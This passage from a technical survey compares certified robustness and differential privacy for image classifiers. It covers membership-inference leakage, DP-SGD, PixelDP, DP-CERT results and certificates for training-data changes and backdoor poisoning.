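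Song and colleagues leave this question open. The conflict may be real, because robust training methods minimise the loss over a ball around each training record, which increases that record's influence on the model. In Song and colleagues' adversarial training experiments on CIFAR-10, leakage rose with the ball's radius and with the share of training images that the method attacked. Even the regularised Yale Face network was 11 percentage points less accurate on attacked test images than on attacked training images.

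However, a robust network need not treat its training records differently from new ones. If its stability generalised perfectly, the simple attack would fail. Luo and Li point out that nobody has proved the trade-off inevitable, although they think the experiments suggest it may be.

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, tried to settle the matter with a model simple enough to solve. Each example has d input values, with an average of μ in one class and −μ in the other, and a standard deviation of σ. A linear classifier learns from n examples, and no weight may exceed γ. Leakage depends on the loss gap, which is the average test loss minus the average training loss:

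natural gap = dγσ √(2/(πn)) × E(0)

adversarial gap = dγσ √(2/(πn)) × ( E(ε) + E(−ε) − E(0) )

Here E(a) stands for exp(−n(μ + a)²/(2σ²)). With d = 100, n = 5 and μ = σ = γ = 1, the natural gap is 2.9. Adversarial training at ε = 0.5 raises the gap to 16.3, but at ε = 2 the gap falls almost to zero. Hayes concludes that adversarial training can increase or reduce leakage. Both gaps shrink towards zero as the training set grows.

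The favourable case is weaker than it appears, because ε = 2μ is enough to move a typical example of one class to the centre of the other. The formula for the adversarially trained weights also gives a weight the wrong sign when its input averages μ in the training data and ε = 2μ. The worst-case loss for that weight w is −wμ + 2μ|w|, which is lowest at w = 0. The correct solution therefore leaks no training data, but only because the classifier hasn't learned from it.

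Hayes also trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a more realistic radius of 8/255. The adversarially trained networks resisted membership attacks better than the naturally trained ones when the training set had 200 to 500 images, but leaked more when it was larger. A few hundred images are too few to train a useful CIFAR-10 classifier, so this exception matters little in practice.

Li and colleagues argue against a necessary trade-off on different grounds, finding that stronger robustness does not have to mean more leakage among adversarially trained networks. They also dispute that the gap between training and test accuracy is the main cause of leakage. Across networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of data augmentation, the correlation between this gap and leakage was 0.71 for a confidence attack but only 0.22 for LiRA. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning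 Models* (2021) describes the same disagreement, with one analysis attributing leakage to overfitting alone and another to the memorisation of hard examples.

For robust training, the paper's own results support the gap explanation better than this low correlation suggests. In the LiRA table, the share of CIFAR-10 members found rises with the accuracy gap in every row, and on CIFAR-100 only the last two rows break the pattern. A comparison of five training methods cannot establish a cause, but it suggests that a network whose robustness generalises better will usually leak less about its training data.

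Certified training does not always leak more about the training data than natural training does. The IBP network on Fashion-MNIST had 74.2% certified accuracy, and attacks on it succeeded less often than attacks on the natural network. But its clean accuracy was six points lower. It is still unknown whether a certified network can fit its data well enough to match a natural network's accuracy without leaking more.

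### An experiment that could answer the question

A good test would compare certified and natural networks of equal clean accuracy, using an attack that can identify individual records. Li and colleagues' set-up is a suitable start. For each training method, they trained 128 networks on random halves of 60,000 images, so that each image was in exactly 64 of the training sets. They then attacked ten of the networks, using the other 127 as shadow models each time.

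On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, the comparison needs at least four groups with the same CNN-7 architecture:

- natural training to the end
- natural training, stopped when its clean accuracy matches that of the certified networks
- adversarial training with PGD
- certified training with a mixed loss such as CC-IBP

A fifth group of networks could be trained on noisy images and classify by majority vote. The early-stopped group matters because a less accurate network may leak less for reasons unrelated to certification.

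LiRA should then be run separately on the clean confidence, the confidence after a PGD attack, the verified margin and, for smoothed models, the vote share, because a certified network's bounds may reveal its training data even if its clean predictions appear to reveal nothing. The results should include the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the precision when 1% of candidates are members, and the results of repeating the test with new shadow models.

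Training the networks would take a lot of compute but is feasible. De Palma's distilled network took 4.5 hours to train, so 128 of them would take about 24 days on one graphics processor, and less with half the training data. Complete verification would take too long, because at 11 seconds per image, checking 60,000 images on 128 networks would take more than two and a half years. Fast bounds are enough, because the attacker needs only a difference between members and non-members, not a proof.

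A further group of networks would test the proposed mechanism directly. Each network would be trained with the certified loss on half of its private records and on a set of public images, and with the ordinary loss on its other private records. If enforced stability exposes a record, the records trained with the ordinary loss should leak about as much as they would under natural training. Song and colleagues ran a similar test, applying PGD to only half of the training images. The best attack accuracy fell from 75.67% to 67.20%, but they did not report it separately for the two halves.

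If regularisation or more data closes the gap between certified accuracy on training and test images, and leakage then falls to the level of the early-stopped natural networks, the conflict comes from poor generalisation and better training can remove it. If the gap closes but the certified networks still leak more at equal clean accuracy, stability itself is part of the cause. However many certified networks leak, they cannot prove that the conflict is fundamental, because one accurate certified network that leaks no more than its natural counterpart would disprove it.

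A builder who cannot train 128 networks can still check for a large leak. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* proposes estimating a model's vulnerability to membership inference from only its training and test losses, which its developer already has. If the model is certified, the builder can also run the verifier on 500 training inputs and 500 test inputs. Adding half the difference in certified accuracy to 50% gives the accuracy of the simple attack to within about three percentage points. A small difference does not rule out a leak, because a stronger attack may still identify unusual records.

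## Training for certified robustness and differential privacy together

Differential privacy gives a proof that covers every attack on the training records, whereas a failed membership attack does not prove that the training data is private, because a stronger attack may succeed. A robustness certificate similarly covers every perturbation in a ball around an input. The two guarantees use similar mathematics but protect different things, and a builder who wants both has to obtain each separately.

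### The definition

Let M be a randomized algorithm, such as a training procedure that takes a dataset and returns a model. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one record. M is differentially private with budget b and failure term δ if, for all neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

P( M(D) is in S ) ≤ e^b × P( M(D′) is in S ) + δ.

Most researchers write the privacy budget as ε, which is also the symbol for the radius of a perturbation ball. A smaller budget means more privacy. The parameter δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and is usually set below one divided by the number of records.

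The definition directly limits membership inference. Let D contain a particular record, let D′ lack it, and let S be the set of models for which an attacker guesses "member". The inequality then limits the attacker's true-positive rate to at most e^b times the false-positive rate, plus δ. The table shows the resulting limits when δ is negligible.

| Budget b | Most members an attack can find at 0.1% false positives | Highest accuracy on a balanced test |
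|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 95.3% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A privacy budget of 3 therefore allows an attacker high average accuracy in the worst case, but still limits how often the attacker can confidently identify training examples. Without differential privacy, the attack of Li and colleagues identified 23.8% of the training examples of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at the same false-positive rate.

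The privacy guarantee also holds under post-processing, so nothing computed from the finished model can weaken it. The same limits apply to what an attacker can learn about individual training examples by reading certified radii or running a verifier on the model.

### Protecting pixels instead of training records

PixelDP, which Lécuyer and others introduced in 2019, applies this definition to a single image. Two images count as neighbours if they lie within a chosen distance r of each other (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, 2024). The algorithm M is a trained classifier that adds noise to the image before labelling it.

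Suppose that this noisy classifier labels the image x as class A with probability p_A and as the runner-up B with probability p_B. For any neighbour x′, the definition gives

probability of A at x′ ≥ (p_A − δ)/e^b

probability of B at x′ ≤ e^b × p_B + δ.

If the first limit is above the second, A beats B at every neighbour, so the prediction has a certificate of radius r.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and b = 1, class A stays ahead for any δ up to 0.246. At δ = 0.246, a standard formula for Gaussian noise, r = bσ/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), gives a radius of 0.28. This is the PixelDP radius from the section on smoothing, where the formula of Cohen and colleagues gave 1.16.

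PixelDP's inequality compares two inputs to the same trained classifier. It does not cover a change to a training record, which could produce a different classifier. For example, a classifier could ignore its input and always return the diagnosis of the first patient in its training file. Its output is the same for every input, so the input has perfect privacy (b = 0) and an unlimited certified radius, yet every answer reveals that patient's diagnosis. Song and colleagues found that a PixelDP classifier leaked more about its training set than an ordinary one.

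### Recovering the larger radius

PixelDP's radius is small because a single pair of numbers, b and δ, describes Gaussian noise only roughly. A later definition, f-differential privacy, uses a whole curve. Imagine an observer who sees the output and has to decide whether the input was x or x′. If the observer wrongly answers x′ with probability a, then f(a) is a lower limit on the probability of wrongly answering x. For Gaussian noise and inputs at most r apart, the curve is

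f(a) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − r/σ ).

Lyu and colleagues use this curve to recover the radius of Cohen and colleagues. First, let the observer answer x′ whenever the output is anything but A. At x, this is wrong with probability 1 − p_A. At x′, it is wrong whenever the output is A, so the probability of A at x′ is at least f(1 − p_A). Next, let the observer answer x′ only when the output is B. By the same reasoning, the probability of B at x′ is at most 1 − f(p_B). Inserting the curve gives

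probability of A at x′ ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ )

probability of B at x′ ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ ).

The two limits meet at r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is exactly the earlier radius.

The new proof is useful because privacy researchers already know how to combine several noisy steps. If a defence looks at the image k times, with noise levels σ₁ to σ_k, the radius is the same as for a single look with

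σ = 1/√( 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k² ).

This holds even if each step depends on what the earlier steps produced. Adaptive Randomized Smoothing uses two steps against l-infinity attacks. The first adds strong noise to the image and computes a mask, a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The second multiplies the original image by the mask and adds fresh noise. Masking reduces the total change an l-infinity attacker can make to the image, so the second step needs less noise for the same guarantee.

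Suppose the total noise level is 0.5 and the first step uses σ₁ = 1. The formula then allows σ₂ = 0.58. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels, the largest possible change is half as large in l2 norm, so the second step needs half as much noise, 0.29. The important pixels therefore reach the classifier with less noise than under ordinary smoothing at 0.5. This reduction doesn't apply to l2 attacks, because an l2 attacker can put the whole change into the pixels that remain.

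Lyu and colleagues report that clean accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points on a benchmark they built from CIFAR-10, and by up to 7.7 points on face attributes. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. The large gains came from tasks in which only part of the image matters.

### The DP-SGD step

To protect training records, the noise has to enter during training. DP-SGD, which Abadi and others introduced in 2016, changes the ordinary gradient step in two ways. It computes a separate gradient g_i for each record in a batch and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C. It then adds Gaussian noise to their sum:

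clip(g) = g × min( 1, C/‖g‖ )

new θ = θ − (λ/n) × ( Σ clip(g_i) + ρC × noise )

Here λ is the learning rate, n is the batch size, ρ is the noise multiplier, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for each parameter. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.

Adding or removing one record changes the clipped sum by at most C, and the noise has standard deviation ρC. Their ratio, 1/ρ, plays the same role as r/σ in smoothing. C cancels out, so the privacy budget depends on ρ, the number of steps and how training draws its batches, but not on C.

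Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained an MNIST network for 50 epochs, or about 11,700 steps, with batches of 256 and ρ = 1.3. Each record has only a 0.4% chance of being in any one random batch, and the attacker doesn't know which batches contain it, so the privacy budget stays below 5 at δ = 0.000001. If every step used every record, the combined ratio would be √11,700/1.3 ≈ 83, which gives effectively no privacy.

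| | PixelDP and randomized smoothing | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | the input to a finished classifier | one training record |
| Size of the change | up to a chosen distance | any |
| Where the noise goes | into the input, at prediction time | into the gradients, during training |
| What stays similar | the votes for each class | the distribution of trained models |

### Whether private training makes a network less robust

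Tursynbek and colleagues compared their private network with one of the same architecture trained normally. The table shows accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack.

| l-infinity radius | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

At a radius of 0.1, the gap was more than seven times as large as the gap in clean accuracy. The private network's estimated l2 distance to the nearest decision boundary was also 16% shorter on average. It also performed poorly under ordinary image changes. On brightened images, its accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 96.7% for the ordinary network.

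On CIFAR-10, the estimated distances fell by 11%. However, the l-infinity distance reported there is larger than the l2 distance, which is impossible if both measure the distance to the nearest boundary, so at least one figure must be wrong.

With a large clipping limit, the private network seemed to become more robust to a one-step attack. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) examined this effect in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, using two MNIST networks, a version of the standard LeNet and a custom one. They also ran the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original. Because this attack uses only the predicted classes, it works even when the network's gradients are useless. Each figure below is the share of 1,000 correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded within the given l2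 distance.

| Training | LeNet, distance 1 | LeNet, distance 2 | Custom, distance 1 | Custom, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 79.4% | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| DP-SGD, ρ = 1.3, C = 1 | 38.5% | 75.7% | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| DP-SGD, ρ = 1.3, C = 10 | 57.2% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| DP-SGD, ρ = 2, C = 10 | 65.2% | 94.7% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

PGD failed on some images against the custom network in the last row, no matter how many steps the attack took, but the Boundary Attack succeeded almost every time. The network's apparent robustness came from masked gradients, which Athalye and colleagues had also found in defences against adversarial examples. Many gradients in such networks were zero, and others were extremely large.

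Boenisch and colleagues conclude that private training reduces robustness, but their table shows severe damage only at C = 10. With C = 1, both private networks were somewhat easier to attack than the ordinary ones at distance 1 and harder to attack at distance 2. The second and third rows have the same privacy budget, so a builder can choose the smaller C without giving up any privacy.

Cresswell cites the same paper as evidence that DP-SGD raised the success of membership inference from 19% to 95%, but the paper's experiments did not test membership inference. The figures are success rates for the Boundary Attack, which reached 19.1% against the ordinary custom network and 95.3% against the same architecture with ρ = 2 and C = 5, at an l2 distance of 1. Boenisch and colleagues chose that setting to demonstrate gradient masking, so it does not represent private training in general.

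Zhang and Bu take the opposite view in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022). Some results in *Augment then Smooth* (2023) support this view. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues smoothed well-trained private and ordinary networks and certified them at an l2 radius of 0.25. With σ = 0.25, the private network had higher certified accuracy than the ordinary one on MNIST (88.3% against 83.6%) but lower on Fashion-MNIST (53.2% against 55.5%). Both had very low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (3.3% against 9.5%).

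DP-SGD therefore does not always harm robustness, and much of the reported damage depends on its settings. But it does not produce good certificates either, because smoothing needs a base classifier that is accurate on noisy images, and none of these networks were trained on them.

### Why noisy copies strain the privacy accounting

Training on noisy copies, as Cohen and colleagues did, can improve certified robustness but complicates privacy, because every copy carries information about the original record. If training treats an image and four noisy copies as five separate records, each can contribute a gradient of length C, so one person's image can move the sum by 5C. The noise added to that sum would have to be five times as strong to give the same privacy. Adversarial copies raise the same problem, because the attack computes them from the private image.

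DP-CERT, the method of Wu and colleagues, combines the copies before they reach the clipping step. For an image x_i with K altered copies x_i¹ to x_i^K, and with x_i⁰ for the original, it uses

clip( (1/(K + 1)) × Σ ∇L(x_i^j) ), with the sum running from j = 0 to K.

Training averages the gradients from all the copies of an image and clips the average to a norm of at most C, so each image can change the batch's gradient sum by at most C. The rest of DP-SGD stays the same, and the copies use no extra privacy budget. De and others introduced this averaging in 2022 to make private training more accurate. Wu and colleagues applied it to the noisy copies that smoothing needs.

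After training, developers smooth the network in the usual way. Smoothing uses only the trained model and the new input, so it counts as post-processing and keeps the privacy guarantee intact. But publishing which training images have certificates uses the private data a second time, and the original guarantee does not cover that use.

Wu and colleagues tested four versions. DP-Gaussian trains only on noisy copies of each image. DP-SmoothAdv attacks the smoothed classifier during training. DP-Stability adds a penalty when the predictions for an image and its noisy copies differ, and DP-MACER adds a term that rewards larger certified radii.

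### What DP-CERT achieved

All the private networks had a privacy budget of ε = 3 at δ = 0.00001. Wu and colleagues trained a four-layer network from scratch for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, so the privacy guarantee covers the CIFAR-10 images but not the ImageNet images. PSAC is a variant of DP-SGD that adapts the clipping to each record. The table shows results at σ = 0.25, with certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.25.

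| Training | MNIST, clean | certified | Fashion-MNIST, clean | certified | CIFAR-10, clean | certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no privacy | 99.1% | 83.6% | 89.3% | 55.5% | 94.8% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 98.1% | 88.3% | 85.9% | 53.2% | 89.7% | 3.3% |
| PSAC | 98.3% | 88.5% | 86.3% | 49.0% | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| DP-Gaussian | 98.1% | 95.7% | 84.8% | 75.8% | 87.6% | 41.8% |
| DP-SmoothAdv | 98.1% | 96.0% | 84.0% | 75.9% | 87.9% | 44.3% |
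| DP-Stability | 97.9% | 95.9% | 84.2% | 75.7% | 88.5% | 41.6% |
| DP-MACER | 98.1% | 95.6% | 84.8% | 75.8% | 87.5% | 41.7% |

Adding noisy copies of the training images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3% to 41.8%, while clean accuracy fell by only two percentage points. The more elaborate versions added little, so Wu and colleagues recommend DP-Gaussian for training from scratch and DP-Stability for fine-tuning. Using more copies per image hardly changed the certificates in their tests, so a few are enough.

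The clean accuracies are those of the base classifier on images without noise. A user of the certified system gets the smoothed classifier's predictions, which may be less accurate.

The table also doesn't show how much privacy lowers certified accuracy, because the only network in it trained without privacy was also trained without noisy images. For a rough idea, the next table compares the certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25 with that of the best DP-CERT version at each noise level.

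| σ | Best DP-CERT version | Cohen and colleagues, no privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44.3% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 25.4% | 41% |

The private networks are 16 to 20 points behind Cohen and colleagues' networks, even though the private ones were pretrained on ImageNet and the others were trained from scratch. The architectures also differ, so the gap is only an estimate of the effect of private training. A direct test would fine-tune the same transformer on the same noisy copies, once with DP-SGD and once without.

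Three earlier methods also combined the two guarantees. SecureSGD used PixelDP with gradient noise that varies between parameters. StoBatch trained a private autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, and then trained a classifier on the reconstructions with adversarial examples. TransDenoiser put a privately trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier.

Wu and colleagues copied the published CIFAR-10 results for these methods instead of rerunning them, and plotted every method relative to TransDenoiser, without absolute figures. At a radius of 0.7, they put the best DP-CERT version "over 250% better", which would mean more than 3.5 times the accuracy, but in their abstract they describe the gain as up to 2.5 times. The networks also differed, with a transformer for DP-CERT and an older convolutional network for TransDenoiser. DP-CERT's clearest advantage is its simplicity,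 because it needs no extra network and runs in standard DP-SGD software.

Wu and colleagues also found that, after plain DP-SGD, the loss was very sensitive to small changes in some MNIST images and much less so in others. This may be because clipping weakens the influence of unusual records, which have large gradients, so the network never learns them properly. Training on noisy copies reduced the number of highly sensitive images, and images with larger certified radii tended to have smaller local Lipschitz constants.

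Clipping may harm some classes more than others for the same reason. Cresswell describes how DP-SGD lowers accuracy most for groups that are rare or hard to classify. Mohapatra and colleagues found that smoothing also lowers accuracy unevenly across classes. Wu and colleagues did not test how the two effects combine.

The same method should work for training with bounds such as IBP, because the privacy proof holds for any loss computed separately for each record. Batch normalisation is one obstacle, because it speeds up IBP training but makes each record's gradient depend on the other records in the batch. Anyone combining the two would have to replace it, for example with group normalisation, which rescales each record separately.

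### Using a certificate to hide the input

A prediction can also reveal something about the person who asked for it. Suppose a health service recommends insulin to a user, and an observer sees the recommendation and already knows the user's age, height and sex. The observer can then work out which body weights would have led to that recommendation. DP-SGD does not prevent this, because the user need not be in the training data.

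Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, use certificates for this purpose. An input x has Robust Privacy with radius R and failure probability α if, with probability at least 1 − α, every input within R of x gets the same prediction. This is an ordinary robustness certificate under a new name, and the new part is what they prove from it. If an observer sees one prediction and has to guess whether it came from x or from a chosen neighbour x′, then

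probability of a correct guess ≤ ½ + α/2.

With probability at least 1 − α, both inputs get the same prediction, so the observer can only guess and is right half the time. When the predictions differ, the observer may always be right. So with α = 0.01, the observer is right at most 50.5% of the time.

Jin and colleagues tested this on 100,000 medical insurance records. A model based on decision trees predicted whether a person was at high risk, and the attacker knew everything about the person except age. For a person with a high-risk prediction, the attacker searched between 0 and 60 for the youngest age that would still give that prediction. The table shows the median range of ages the attacker could not rule out when each prediction used 5,000 noisy copies.

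| Defence | Accuracy | Ages the attacker could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 23.5 years |
| smoothing, σ = 0.6 | 92.9% | 27.7 years |
| smoothing, σ = 1.0 | 84.2% | 30.0 years |

The protection is modest. At the highest noise level, the range grew by six and a half years, and accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. Jin and colleagues point out that the search stopped at age 60, so the true range may have grown by more.

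The second test used model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a typical image of a class from the model's answers. The target was a classifier that recognises 1,000 celebrities. The attacker saw only the predicted names and made small changes to a synthetic face to see which altered the prediction. Smoothing hides the effects of many of these changes. Randomized response, an older technique, sometimes replaces the predicted name with a random one.

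| Defence | Accuracy | Successful reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 73% |
| randomized response | 95.4% | 71% |
| DP-SGD, weakest noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, stronger noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |

Smoothing gave the best results here, but the comparison is little guide to how it would work with useful differential privacy. The DP-SGD networks had privacy budgets between 3 million and 115 million, which Jin and colleagues acknowledge make the formal guarantee meaningless. The smoothed classifier also took a majority vote over at most 100 noisy copies and always returned a prediction without checking whether it could be certified, so its results measure resistance to the attack and don't prove robustness. The attack used its recommended settings, and an attacker who knew about the smoothing could try larger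 changes.

Robust Privacy did not stop model distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy of the model from many queries. Increasing the noise enough to make the copy worse also made the protected model worse. Robust Privacy's guarantee also weakens near a decision boundary, where the certified radius approaches zero.

Certified robustness does not hide who was in the training set. In a face-recognition test by Song and colleagues, the certificates helped to reveal membership. Jin and colleagues suggest combining Robust Privacy with differentially private training, but do not specify what the combination would guarantee.

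### Certifying the training process

A third kind of certificate concerns whether a changed training record could have altered a prediction. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compute such certificates by applying bound propagation to training. They calculate a range for each parameter, rather than each neuron, that contains every value training could have produced after an allowed change to the data.

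Suppose a parameter is trained with a learning rate of 0.1 on batches of 100 records, with gradients clipped to between −1 and 1. Replacing one record changes the average gradient by at most 0.02, so it changes the parameter's new value by at most 0.002. The next step therefore starts from a range of possible parameter values, which produces a range of possible gradients for each of the 100 records. The calculation carries these ranges through every step of training. If all the parameter values in the final ranges give an input the same class, no allowed change to the training data could have altered that prediction.

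As with IBP, the ranges are valid but may be much too wide, and the error can build up over many steps. Sosnin and colleagues therefore also use tighter bounds from mixed-integer programming, which take more computation.

These certificates can cover requests to delete a person's data and data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful training records. They can also help with private prediction, which adds noise to a model's answers instead of its training. Ordinary methods add enough noise for the worst possible dataset, but a certificate can show that a particular prediction is stable and needs less. A certificate alone does not provide differential privacy, because that guarantee must hold for all neighbouring datasets, and whether a certificate exists depends on the private data. The noise must also account for this dependence.

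*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* addresses backdoor poisoning, in which planted records teach the model to react to a hidden trigger in later inputs. DP-SGD alone gives only weak protection against poisoned records. With a privacy budget of 3, changing one record can make an outcome up to 20 times as likely, and changing three can make it up to about 8,000 times as likely, so the formal limit soon becomes too loose to rule anything out.
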